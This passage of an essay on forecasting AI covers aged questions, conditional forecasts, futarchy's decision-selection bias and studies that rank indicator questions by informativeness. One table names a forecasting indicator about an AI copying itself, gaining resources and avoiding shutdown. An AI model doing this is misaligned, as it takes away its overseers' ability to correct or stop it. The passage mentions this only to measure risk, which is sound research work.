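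Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommends reciprocal scoring as a supplement to ordinary scores for long-range scenarios and other subjects that are hard to score objectively. A future panel vote takes longer than reciprocal scoring, but the voters will have seen what happened.

### Replacing questions that have aged

Replacing questions regularly is another way to deal with ageing, and AI has made it much easier. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, built a system in which AI agents read news articles and company forecasts, research the subject online and draft questions. Other agents rate each draft on quality, ambiguity and whether an AI could settle it, and keep only drafts with the top rating on all three. The system wrote 14,073 questions in autumn 2025, of which 1,499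 remained after these checks and duplicate removal.

Three copies of an AI agent then settled the questions, with a different model breaking ties. An expert who checked 100 of them by hand found four mistakes, which suggests an error rate of about 5%. Three of the 100 questions should have been annulled, meaning cancelled without an answer. The estimated annulment rate is about 4%, compared with roughly 8% on Metaculus, although many Metaculus questions stay open for years and have more time to go wrong. Human reviewers judged the questions more harshly. They accepted 75% of the 149 they reviewed, called 17% trivial or uninteresting, and rejected 8% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

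Settling a question by hand took 13 minutes on average, so 1,499 questions would take one person about 325 hours. Accuracy on the questions also depended on skill, since stronger AI models forecast them better than weaker ones.

The system's main weakness, failing to annul bad questions, matters most for old questions. It annulled only 5 of the 1,499 questions, but the hand-checked sample suggests that around 50 should have been annulled. The AI agents tended to accept search results without checking whether the question's rules allowed the source. In two of the three bad questions, the named source had never published the data, and in the third a US government shutdown had stopped the data collection. The same agents might settle a 15-year-old question by substituting a similar statistic without saying so, where a careful human would notice that the original no longer exists.

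Every question in the test was due within about three months, so the criteria had little time to become outdated. Few questions concerned science or technology, because the system drew mainly on current news. The test shows that organisations can use AI to write new questions cheaply every year or quarter, but not that AI can write a question that will still make sense in 2040.

Replacing a benchmark also breaks the record, because a forecast of the 2026 FrontierMath score gives no information about the score on its replacement. Forecasters can link the two benchmarks by answering questions about both for a year, much as statisticians price the old and new baskets of goods together when they update a price index. The overlap has to start before models near the top score on the old benchmark, because once they all score above 90%, a year of shared answers will reveal almost nothing about how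 the two compare.

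## Conditional and unconditional questions

Even a question with clear criteria and a lasting data source can produce a forecast that nobody can use for planning if the answer depends mostly on some other event. For example, whether AI will do most AI research by 2030 depends heavily on whether governments or companies deliberately slow its development. An unconditional forecast averages over both possibilities, while a conditional forecast assumes one of them.

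Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 60% chance of reaching this milestone if nobody slows development and a 15% chance if somebody does, and thinks a slowdown has a 30% chance of happening. The unconditional forecast is the average of the two, weighted by how likely each world is:

0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 15% = 46.5%

An unconditional probability must lie between the two conditional ones. Someone who gives 10% overall, 12% with a slowdown and 20% without one has made a mistake, whatever the odds of a slowdown.

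The single figure, 46.5%, suits a bettor, who wins or loses on the milestone however it comes about. A government deciding whether to impose the slowdown needs the two conditional figures, 60% and 15%. The 46.5% is of little use to it because it includes the forecaster's guess about what the government will do.

### Averages that describe no likely world

Averaging conditional forecasts is more misleading for quantities than for yes-or-no events. Suppose a forecaster expects companies to spend about $2 trillion on AI data centres in 2030 without a slowdown, give or take $0.2 trillion, and about $0.5 trillion with one. If a slowdown has a 30% chance, the average is $1.55 trillion, which the forecaster thinks companies will almost certainly not spend. An electricity company that built for the average would have too little capacity without a slowdown and about three times what it needed with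 one.

The median, about $1.9 trillion, isn't much better. It is a plausible outcome, but it doesn't show the 30% chance that spending will be about a quarter as large. A single range doesn't show the two peaks, as with dates when a pause is possible. Giving the two forecasts and the 30% keeps this information and takes only one extra sentence.

### Forecasts that assume no slowdown

The AI Futures Project's recent forecasts are conditional. Lifland and colleagues moved their date for AI researchers to 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". The group had settled on this approach in August. Until then, some members had assumed that no government would intervene, although the group's documents implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns. Members may therefore have been answering different questions when they gave dates in earlier years.

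This assumption makes sense because people who study AI research may have no special insight into what Congress or the Chinese government will do. It lets them forecast the technology and leave the politics to others. But a reader who wants to know how likely the outcome is overall also has to estimate the chance of a slowdown and the chance of the outcome if one happens.

The middle of the range that Lifland and colleagues gave for AI matching top experts before 2028 is 50%. If that is the chance without a slowdown, and the chance with one is only 5%, a reader who thinks a slowdown is 10% likely should put the overall probability at 46%. The overall probability falls to 37% if a slowdown is 30% likely, and to 23% if it is 60% likely. A newspaper that reports "a 50% chance before 2028" without the condition is in effect assuming that no slowdown will happen.

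The omission matters because the same post calls for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If that happens, nobody will be able to score the forecast. The word "substantial" is also vague. If companies delayed a model by three months for safety tests and the milestone arrived in February 2028, the forecasters and their critics could disagree about whether the condition had held.

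### Economists' forecasts under three AI scenarios

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, collected conditional and unconditional forecasts about the US economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. They paid the experts for five to ten hours of work. Only about 3% of the experts they contacted finished the survey, and just two of the 69 economists came from their list of well-known economists, which included Nobel prize winners. Adjusting the economists' answers for experience and region made little difference.

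Participants first read three descriptions of what AI could do in 2030 as cheaply and reliably as people do today, whether or not businesses had adopted it. The table gives a few details and the economists' average probabilities.

| Scenario | Research | Software | Robots | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Writes literature reviews like a capable PhD student | Does half of freelance jobs that take a person a day | Unload dishwashers in some homes | 39% |
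| Moderate | Automated labs make rapid advances in solar cells | Does almost all freelance jobs that take five days | Wash dishes as fast as people | 47% |
| Rapid | Cuts years of research to months or days | Outperforms all freelance software engineers | Help in any home or factory | 14% |

The superforecasters gave the rapid scenario a 13% chance, and the public gave it 18%. Participants predicted which scenario a panel of experts would choose as the best match, so the 14% is partly a forecast of how a panel will judge AI, as in the expert panel's earlier question.

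Participants then forecast each economic outcome unconditionally and under each of the three scenarios. The table shows median forecasts of annual GDP growth, averaged over the five years before 2030 and before 2050. Growth averaged 2.4% in the five years to 2025.

| Group | 2030, unconditional | 2030, rapid | 2050, unconditional | 2050, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
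| AI experts (company and policy) | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Although the economists gave moderate or rapid progress a combined chance of 61%, their unconditional forecast of 2.5% is barely above recent growth. In their written explanations, they most often said that new technologies take a long time to spread, citing electricity, cars and personal computers. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. Still, eight of the nine government and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues compared with theirs for the same period were lower, at between 1.9% and 2.1%.

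One percentage point of annual growth makes a large difference over 25 years. The US economy would reach $54.7 trillion in 2050 on the rapid path and $43.7 trillion on the unconditional one. The Forecasting Research Institute's public summary, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, notes that US growth last exceeded 3.5% over a ten-year period in 1992–2001.

The economists expected larger changes in who works and who owns what.

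| Outcome | Recent level | 2030, unconditional | 2030, rapid | 2050, unconditional | 2050, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 61.0% | 59.1% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth of households | 71.2% | 73.2% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Workers' share of economic output | 55.5% | 54.3% | 52.0% | 50.0% | 45.0% |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI | 3.4% | 10.1% | 24.2% | 40.0% | 62.0% |
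| US electricity used by AI | 1% | 4.0% | 7.4% | 8.0% | 15.0% |

The ranges are wider under rapid progress. For growth up to 2030, the median economist's 80% range was 1.0% to 4.0% unconditionally and 1.2% to 5.5% under rapid progress. By 2050, the range under rapid progress was 1.0% to 7.0%, from near stagnation to well above the 4.1% average of the 1951 to 1973 boom. In the same scenario, the range for the share of adults working or looking for work was 45.5% to 61%. The unconditional forecasts alone don't show that the economists were least sure about the scenario that would bring the most change.

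### Whether the conditional answers average to the unconditional ones

If the economists were consistent, their scenario forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, should come close to their unconditional forecasts. For most outcomes they do.

| Outcome | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Weighted average | Unconditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, 2030 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
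| Growth in output per hour worked, 2030 | 2.0% | 2.5% | 3.2% | 2.4% | 2.0% |
| Workers' share of output, 2030 | 55.0% | 54.0% | 52.0% | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| AI-assisted work hours, 2030 | 8.0% | 12.9% | 24.2% | 12.6% | 10.1% |
| AI-assisted work hours, 2050 | 25.0% | 44.7% | 62.0% | 39.5% | 40.0% |

This check is only rough because the averaging rule holds for probabilities and averages but not for medians. The gap for AI-assisted work hours in 2030 could come from a few economists who expected very high use, which raises an average more than a median. The gap for output per hour is harder to explain, because the economists' unconditional forecast equals their forecast for slow progress even though they gave faster progress a 61% chance. Some may have rounded to a familiar 2%.

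Karger and colleagues produced part of the agreement themselves by looking for answers that contradicted each other, asking participants to reconsider them, and removing some that participants didn't correct. This changed the group results only slightly.

The ranges were less consistent than the middle estimates. Between 11% and 21% of the economists' answers, depending on the question, implied an impossible result. Suppose someone expects growth of 2.5% overall, with a standard deviation of 1 point, but gives a 20% chance to a rapid scenario in which growth averages 5%, with a standard deviation of 3 points. The rapid scenario alone contributes 0.2 × (3² + 2.5²), or about 3, to the overall variance (the standard deviation squared). But the person's overall variance is only 1, so the other scenarios would need a negative variance. People who make this mistake have usually given too narrow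 an unconditional range because they forgot the unlikely scenario.

Consistent conditional forecasts can stay useful after unconditional ones are out of date. The economists made their forecasts before AI solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems. A reader who now gives the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios probabilities of 10%, 40% and 50% can reuse the economists' growth forecast for each scenario and get an average of 2.9% for 2030. The unconditional forecast of 2.5% can't be updated this way because it has the old probabilities built in.

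### Where the uncertainty comes from

Economists' growth forecasts can vary because progress in AI is uncertain or because its effects on growth are uncertain. Karger and colleagues measured both sources of variation by fitting a bell curve to each economist's growth forecasts, combining the curves, and dividing the total variance into four parts. The survey collected ranges only for the unconditional and rapid-scenario forecasts, so the researchers treated the slow and moderate scenarios as one.

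| Source of the variance in growth forecasts for 2030 | Share |
|---|---|
| One person's uncertainty within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between people about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| One person's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between people about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Differences between scenarios account for about 5% of the variance in the growth forecasts. Learning which scenario would happen would reduce their typical spread from 1.49 percentage points to about 1.46. Among these economists, disagreement about the effects of a given level of AI was about fifty times as large as disagreement about the level. By contrast, Cunningham (2025) had argued that disagreement about AI's economic effects comes mostly from disagreement about how fast AI will progress.

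The scenarios matter so little here because the economists believed that even very capable AI would change growth modestly. They gave rapid progress a 14% chance and expected it to raise growth by about one point, which contributes 0.14 × 0.86 × 1², or 0.12, to a total variance of about 2.2. If they had expected it to raise growth by ten points, this contribution would be 12, and the choice of scenario would account for about 85% of the variance. The 5% is therefore not independent evidence that they are right, and someone who expects explosive growth should find the pace of AI far more important.

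Merging the slow and moderate progress scenarios also makes the share somewhat too low. Separating them, with the median forecasts above, would raise it to about 8% or 9%. Still, a more detailed description of AI in 2030 would hardly narrow these economists' growth forecasts. Conditions about how quickly businesses adopt AI might narrow them more, since slow adoption was the economists' most common reason for expecting modest growth, but nobody has tested this. Much of the 79% probably comes from recessions, wars and other events that no AI scenario covers.

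A scenario about AI progress should help more with forecasting outcomes closer to the technology. The economists' forecasts for AI's share of electricity in 2030 rose from 2.3% in the slow scenario to 7.4% in the rapid one. Disagreement about AI's effects also grows with the horizon. For the share of adults working or looking for work, this disagreement accounted for 12% of the variance in forecasts for 2030 and 40% for 2050.

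### What conditions cost

Nobody can score a forecast whose condition fails. In 2030 the world will match at most one of the three scenarios, so at least two thirds of the conditional forecasts will go unscored. The economists estimate an 86% chance that these will include the forecasts for the rapid scenario, which would matter most for preparing new policies. Scoring them against hypothetical events, as Tetlock and colleagues did with nuclear forecasts, wouldn't help, because nobody knows how the economy would have responded.

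As with questions about 2100, the lack of a score gives forecasters less reason to work carefully and lets them make dramatic claims at little risk. A claim that a ban on large AI models would cause a depression, for example, will rarely be tested. An analyst who makes 20 such forecasts, on unrelated conditions that each have a 10% chance of being met, should expect to score only two and has a 12% chance of scoring none.

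One way around this is to ask about combinations of events. *Futarchy would be better with combinatorial markets* proposes a betting market with four outcomes, one for each pairing of two possible decisions with a good or bad result. Exactly one of the four happens, so every forecast gets a score. The conditional forecast is the probability that a decision is taken and goes well, divided by the probability that it is taken. But this division magnifies errors when the condition is unlikely. If the condition has a 10% chance and the combination 4%, the conditional probability is 40%. A one-point error in the 4% moves it to 30% or 50%.

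Each added condition leaves less evidence. Suppose a forecaster knows of 60 past technologies comparable to AI. Governments licensed 20 of them, and two rival countries dominated 5 of those 20. If half of each group led to a serious accident, the standard error of that share is about 6 percentage points for all 60, 11 for the 20 and 22 for the 5. The five cases resemble AI most closely but give the least precise estimate of the accident rate. A condition is worth adding only if it changes the forecast by more than it increases the standard error.

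The three scenarios have a different problem because each combines several conditions. In the rapid progress scenario, AI surpasses people at research, writing, business and physical work. Two economists who forecast growth under this scenario may have imagined quite different technology, so some of their apparent disagreement about economics could be about AI. Even if they imagined the same mix of abilities, one might expect AI to barely reach the threshold and the other might expect it to go far past it. Karger and colleagues think this had a limited effect because the written explanations mostly departed from the scenarios in the same way, by assuming faster progress in thinking tasks and slower progress in robots.

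The scenarios also describe AI only in 2030. An economist forecasting growth in 2050 "under slow progress" had to make their own assumptions about the next twenty years, when AI could still become extremely capable. This may be one reason disagreement is larger for 2050.

### What a condition reveals and what it causes

A conditional forecast describes the worlds in which the condition holds, which may differ from other worlds in many ways. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that AI is very dangerous and a 70% chance that it is safer. Suppose also that government licensing would halve the risk of a major accident in either case.

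| | Dangerous AI | Safer AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the government requires licences | 60% | 10% |
| Chance of an accident with licences | 20% | 2.5% |
| Chance of an accident without licences | 40% | 5% |

A correct conditional forecast might be a 15% chance of an accident if the government requires licences and an 11% chance if it doesn't. The chance is higher with licensing because governments are more likely to require licences when AI is dangerous, which makes a licensing requirement evidence of danger. The difference doesn't imply that licensing causes accidents.

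*Conditional prediction markets are evidential not causal* distinguishes what happens "in worlds where thing happens" from what happens "if I make thing happen". Forecasts that assume no slowdown can have either meaning. Suppose AI is equally likely to be on a fast or a slow path and, if governments don't intervene, has a 90% chance of reaching a milestone by 2028 on the fast path and a 20% chance on the slow one. Governments intervene half the time on the fast path and a tenth of the time on the slow one. If they never intervened, the chance of reaching the milestone would be 55%. Among the worlds where they happen not to intervene, it is only 45%, because the fast path is less common in those worlds. The AI Futures Project forecasts what is technically feasible, which suggests the meaning that gives 55% here, but a reader who checks the forecast only when no slowdown occurs will be testing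 the one that gives 45%.

The problem is most serious when people use conditional forecasts to choose a policy. The economist Robin Hanson proposed futarchy, in which people bet on the outcome of each option and a government or company chooses an option based on the prices. In a market on one option, all bets are refunded if the decision-maker chooses another.

*Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025), by the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, argues that conditional prediction markets can't show what effect a decision would have. Suppose Tesla's board wants to know whether firing Elon Musk would raise the share price. Traders may think a new chief executive would do slightly better, but they have also heard a rumour that the board's chair hates Musk and might damage the company to hurt him. If the chair fires Musk, the rumour is more likely to be true, so traders will bet on a lower price if he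 goes, even though they believe that replacing him would help.

Using market prices to make the decision doesn't remove the problem. Dynomight gives an example with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails, and somebody may find out which before the market closes. The coin with the higher price is flipped, each bet on it pays $1 for heads, and bets on the other coin are refunded. Coin B trades at a higher price even though coin A is more likely to land heads. A trader who buys coin B for 90 cents gains 10 cents if it always lands heads, and probably gets a refund if it always lands tails, because its price will collapse and coin A will be flipped instead.

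*Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* describes this market, which Bolton Bailey set up on the prediction site Manifold. Traders bid coin B far above coin A. A day before the close, Bailey revealed what kind of coin B was, and the prices then came into line with the true chances.

Dynomight also proves that no payout rule can solve the problem in general. If the market refunds all bets when the price is below some level, the payouts never depend on what would have happened in the cancelled cases. Two traders who agree about every other case will bid the same amount, even if one thinks the policy would have been disastrous in the cancelled cases and the other thinks it would have been harmless. Dynomight still wants more conditional markets, but thinks people should treat their prices like statistical correlations, as one piece of evidence among several.

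### Replies and proposed fixes

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that the coin market and a variation on it both give misleading prices. He blames this on new information appearing after traders set a price but before somebody makes the decision. If the decision follows immediately from the price, no information can come in between. When nobody knows in advance the best time to decide, he suggests holding a new market at each possible moment, with "wait" as one of the options.

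Long before this debate, Hanson listed the problem as "decision selection bias" in *Conditional Markets*, a set of slides from 2002. *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson's essay on the blog Overcoming Bias, uses the example of a board that knows more than the traders. A simplified version of the example has two equally likely situations.

| | Company's value if the board fires the chief executive | Company's value if it doesn't | What the board does |
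|---|---|---|---|
| Situation 1 | 80 | 50 | Fires |
| Situation 2 | 100 | 120 | Keeps |

Firing is slightly better on average, at 90 compared with 85. But the board fires only in the first situation, so a trader who knows this will expect a value of 80 if it fires and 120 if it doesn't. An outsider reading these prices would think firing was a very bad idea. Hanson found that most versions of the example don't reverse the advice in this way, and recommends letting people with inside knowledge trade, so that the prices reflect what the board knows.

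A commenter under Dynomight's essay argued that the prices are wrong mainly for options that are unlikely to be chosen. Suppose amputating a leg is the best treatment for one cancer patient in a hundred, and doctors will run scans before they decide. Traders can bid up the price of amputation at little risk, because they will get their money back unless the scans favour it. If amputation looks likely to go ahead anyway, they lose that protection, and traders who think it is a bad idea will sell. A market might therefore still pick the best option even when its prices for the others are too high. But the commenter added that a rich enough manipulator could push the market into choosing a bad option.

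Choosing the policy at random is the most reliable fix, because a random decision reveals nothing about the world. In Hanson's example, organisers roll two dice and let a coin decide the policy if both show one. Bets count only in those cases. Two ones come up about once in 36 rolls, so organisers would refund about 97% of bets, and traders would have little reason to study the question.

Hanson suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the proposals that the market would otherwise have accepted, which loses less value than adopting proposals that look bad. One reader pointed out that the bets would need to depend on the random rejection itself. If a company considers 100 proposals and would accept 40, it would reject about 2 at random and 60 on their merits. A bet on what happens "if the company rejects the proposal" would still mostly be about the 60 weaker ones.

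A research funder could award some grants by lottery, and a regulator could choose at random which AI companies to inspect first, but a government is unlikely to decide at random whether to license AI. For decisions like that, researchers can ask forecasters directly about cause and effect. Karger and colleagues asked their participants to estimate the effects of six policies, such as retraining workers or a universal basic income, and to ignore the circumstances that might lead a government to adopt them. The median economist thought retraining would add half a percentage point to the share of adults in the labour force in 2030, and a full point under rapid AI progress. Nobody can score these answers properly, because nobody will see the same country in 2030 both with and without the policy.

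Comparing scenarios doesn't fully isolate a cause either. The economists expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall by 7 percentage points by 2050 under rapid progress, and by 2.8 under slow progress. Karger and colleagues attribute the difference of 4.2 points, or about 10 million jobs, to AI. They caution that a world with rapid AI progress would probably differ in other ways too, so the figure may include the effects of those differences.

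### Conditional pairs on Metaculus

Metaculus asks conditional questions in pairs. Forecasters give the probability of an outcome if a condition is met and its probability if the condition isn't met. Once the condition is settled, Metaculus can score one half of the pair and cancels the other. The difference between the halves shows how much the condition changes forecasters' estimates, and anyone can use the averaging rule to check both halves against the unconditional forecast.

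The best-known set of conditional questions on AI is Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024). It includes a question on whether AI will reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100, and four nearer-term questions that an earlier study found most informative about this risk. Each nearer-term question is also combined with the distant one in a conditional pair. Metaculus wanted to compare its users' answers with those of the 21 AI experts and the skilled forecasters in the study. The answers can show which events would change people's minds, but not whether they would be right to change them, since the outcome is due in 2100.

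A pair of conditional forecasts can also change the unconditional one. In *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, Molly (2025) of Metaculus describes an expert who first gives an event a 10% chance. The expert then estimates the probability of a related development, and how likely the event would be with and without it. Combining these estimates gives 13%. This could happen if the development had a 20% chance, and the event had a 45% chance with it and a 5% chance without it (0.2 × 45% + 0.8 × 5%).

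Molly treats the difference between 10% and 13% as useful information because it shows that the development led the expert to reconsider. But the second figure isn't necessarily better. Just naming one way a disaster could happen could raise the estimate, as listing causes of death did in Tversky and Koehler's experiment. Forecasters could test this by considering a development that makes the event less likely and checking whether the total falls.

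To learn whether people are good at conditional forecasts, researchers would need many pairs that settle soon. If each condition had a 20% chance of being met, 250 pairs would give only about 50 scored forecasts of what happens when the condition is met. AI could make this research much cheaper. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, and lists doing the same on conditional questions as the first remaining challenge.

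## Choosing near-term questions that inform distant ones

Conditional pairs like the ones on Metaculus suggest putting exact dates and thresholds in near-term indicator questions, whose answers should change the distant forecast. A question about 2070 can stay broad, because nobody can yet tell which companies, benchmarks or laws will matter by then. For example, a government could keep one broad question about whether AI will cause a catastrophe this century and revise its forecast as a dozen precise questions about 2028 and 2030 are resolved.

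Near-term questions help with long-range forecasting only if their answers are informative about the distant future. Thousands of precise questions about AI will be resolved by 2030, but most of the answers would barely change anyone's view of 2070.

### What an answer is worth

The value of information is how much, on average, a forecaster expects the answer to one question to change their forecast of another. In the Forecasting Research Institute study behind the Metaculus pairs, *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), the researchers calculated it like this:

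value of information = P(c) × D(P(U|c), P(U)) + (1 − P(c)) × D(P(U|not c), P(U))

Here U is the distant outcome, c is the indicator, and P(U|c) is the probability of U if the indicator happens. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the change from an old probability p to a new one q:

D(q, p) = q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The formula weights each possible change in the forecast by how likely that change is. The result is the improvement in logarithmic score that the forecaster expects from learning the indicator's answer.

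Suppose a forecaster gives an indicator a 20% chance of happening by 2030. They put the risk of an AI catastrophe this century at 10% if the indicator happens and 2.5% if it doesn't, which makes 4% overall (0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2.5%). Measured by KL divergence with natural logarithms, the change from 4% to 10% is 0.0335 and the change from 4% to 2.5% is 0.0034. The value of information is 0.2 × 0.0335 + 0.8 × 0.0034, or 0.0094.

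That number is hard to interpret without comparing it with the value of the best possible question, which is the distant question itself. Its answer would move the forecast to 0% or 100%, and its value is −p log(p) − (1 − p) log(1 − p). At p = 4%, this is 0.168, so the indicator has 5.6% of the maximum value. The table compares it with two other indicators for the same forecaster.

| Indicator | Chance it happens | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't | Share of maximum |
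|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain, with a moderate effect | 20% | 10% | 2.5% | 5.6% |
| Dramatic but unlikely | 1% | 40% | 3.6% | 3.9% |
| Almost expected | 90% | 4.3% | 1.3% | 0.8% |

The dramatic event would raise the risk tenfold, but the forecaster is 99% sure of learning almost nothing from the question.

Percentages of the maximum also allow comparisons between people with very different views. The maximum is about 70 times as large for someone who puts the risk at 25% as for someone who puts it at 0.1%, because the second person is already nearly certain. The percentage depends on the scoring rule, however. The 20% indicator achieves only 2.3% of the maximum on the Brier score, which gives less weight than the logarithmic score to changes between small probabilities.

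The formula also takes the forecaster's beliefs as given. Someone convinced that comets bring disaster would find the next comet highly informative.

### Turning interviews into questions

McCaslin and colleagues interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and related risks for about an hour each. They asked for the probability that AI would reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100, then for events with at least a 10% chance of happening that would change that probability. Most interviewees described increasingly worrying signs at three dates. The researchers offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions.

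The experts, few of whom had much practice writing exact criteria, left that to a team of question writers, who turned the experts' ideas into 75 questions but never finished the wording of some. The writers tried to avoid questions with near-certain answers by moving thresholds or removing parts. For example, one expert wanted to know whether the heads of safety at leading AI organisations would put the chance of extinction at 95% if they trained a human-level system with existing methods. The finished question needs only a median answer above 50%, because a 95% threshold would almost guarantee a "no", from which forecasters would learn nothing new.

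The interviewers also had trouble with dates. They first used 2030, 2050 and 2070 for everyone, but these years didn't suit people who expected fast progress. Someone who thinks AI will transform the world by 2035 has little use for an indicator due in 2050. So the interviewers let people choose their own years, and five of the 75 questions came from ideas about 2026 or 2027. The writers still gave some of these five a deadline of 2030, which made their conditions easier to meet but delayed the warning.

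### How informative the questions were

Eight superforecasters first spent about a minute rating each question. The researchers used these ratings, along with some from colleagues who stood in for the experts, to choose a shorter list. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each remaining question. In all, they rated 13 questions from the interviews and 10 of the most popular AI questions on Metaculus and Manifold.

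| Question | Source | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people by 2050, unintentionally, and the world responds poorly | Interviews | 6.34% |
| AI shuts many people out of money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs by 2030 | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | Interviews | 1.68% |
| OpenAI announces by mid-2027 that it has solved the alignment of superintelligence | Popular | 0.28% |
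| An AI passes a strict Turing test before 2030 | Popular | 0.27% |
| A language model beats a chess grandmaster by 2028 | Popular | 0.00% |

Among questions due by about 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular questions from forecasting sites (p = .025). For 2050 to 2070 they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .10). The comparison favours the interviews because people on forecasting sites choose questions that interest them, without trying to make them informative about extinction.

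Even the answer to the best question would, on average, remove only about 6% of a superforecaster's uncertainty. The question scores high because the superforecasters thought the disaster it describes would multiply the risk of extinction by 23, although they gave that disaster only a 6% chance.

Both of the top scores depend heavily on one person. For the question about AI shutting people out, one superforecaster's answers scored 25% of the maximum. They gave the event a 0.5% chance but said it would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10%, so the event accounted for half of their total extinction risk. The other seven superforecasters averaged about 0.5% of the maximum. If we use that average as the question's score, the interview questions due by 2030 are still about six times as informative as the popular ones.

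The 11 experts who rated questions found distant ones much more informative. Questions due between 2040 and 2070 averaged 5.9% of the maximum value, compared with 0.63% for those due by 2030 (p = .043). Their highest-rated question, at 14.7%, was whether the world would still lack an aligned human-level AI in 2070. A planner who shares their view has to choose between a weak signal in 2030 and a stronger one that may take until 2070.

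### What exact criteria buy

The question about AI shutting people out of ordinary life ranked highest for both groups among the questions due by 2030, and its criteria are unusually detailed. It settles as "yes" if AI systems in any one country meet any of these criteria by 2030.

| What AI systems do | People affected | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Block access to money | 1% of the population, or assets worth 0.5% of GDP | A year |
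| Prevent voting in a liberal democracy | 5% of citizens of voting age | One national election |
| Restrict travel | Over 3% of residents | Three months |
| Restrict access to the internet or parts of it | Over 10% of the population | Three months |
| Legally restrict housing or jobs | Over 5% of citizens | A year |

The thresholds are set high enough to exclude things that already happen. About 2.5% of Americans of voting age cannot vote because of criminal convictions, which is half the share the question requires.

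Listing five alternatives also makes the question more informative. The superforecasters gave a 16% chance that at least one would happen. If the five were independent and equally likely, each would have a chance of about 3.4%. If any one of them would raise a forecaster's estimate of the risk from 4% to 10%, a question about a single alternative would achieve 0.7% of the maximum, and a question about all five would achieve 4.1%. Adding detail makes the event more likely here because each detail is another way for it to happen.

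The numbers don't define when AI systems count as "responsible" for a restriction. If a government used AI to filter the web for a tenth of its population, the question could resolve as "yes", though this might be better evidence about the government than about AI. The expert who suggested the idea had described people losing control of their lives and a feeble attempt to fix it, but the finished criteria leave out the attempt. The detail makes the question easier to resolve but moves it away from what worried the expert.

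### Trying to close a disagreement

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues used indicators to find out why thoughtful people disagree so strongly about whether AI will cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100. In spring 2023 they recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were concerned about AI, mostly safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. The groups spent eight weeks reading, debating and proposing indicators. The median sceptic's forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%.

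The researchers and participants came up with about 250 ideas for questions. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 of these and about an hour on each of four more. The table shows three of the most informative questions due by 2030. All figures are group medians. To get the risk if an event doesn't happen, the researchers applied the averaging rule to the participants' other answers.

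| Event by 2030 | Group | Chance | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median risk of extinction from AI reaches 5% | Sceptics | 5% | 1% | 0.02% | 1.15% |
| | Concerned | 30% | 28% | 16.7% | 0.43% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimate of the risk | Sceptics | 3% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0% |
| | Concerned | 20% | 6% | 32.4% | 2.43% |
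| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | Sceptics | 1% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.90% |
| | Concerned | 25% | 25% | 22.8% | 1.35% |

Each group's best indicator was whether people like themselves would change their minds. This makes sense, since respected colleagues would presumably have a reason. But the indicator doesn't help a planner identify that reason, and nobody will change their mind if everyone waits for their colleagues to do so first.

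The answer to the METR question would bring the groups closest together. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that, for the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, it would on average narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. A "yes" would make the median sceptic ten times as worried, while a "no" would reassure the concerned group because AI would have improved for years without developing these abilities.

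No single question could have done much better. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't coherently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate above 1%. The Forecasting Research Institute also points out that if one question were likely to remove most of a disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

Questions due in 2030 also come too early to test most of what the two groups disagree about. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking tasks by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The groups gave similar chances of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics.

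At least evidence could eventually reduce their disagreement. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast, also found that people differ mainly in their predictions and views of cause and effect, not in their moral values.

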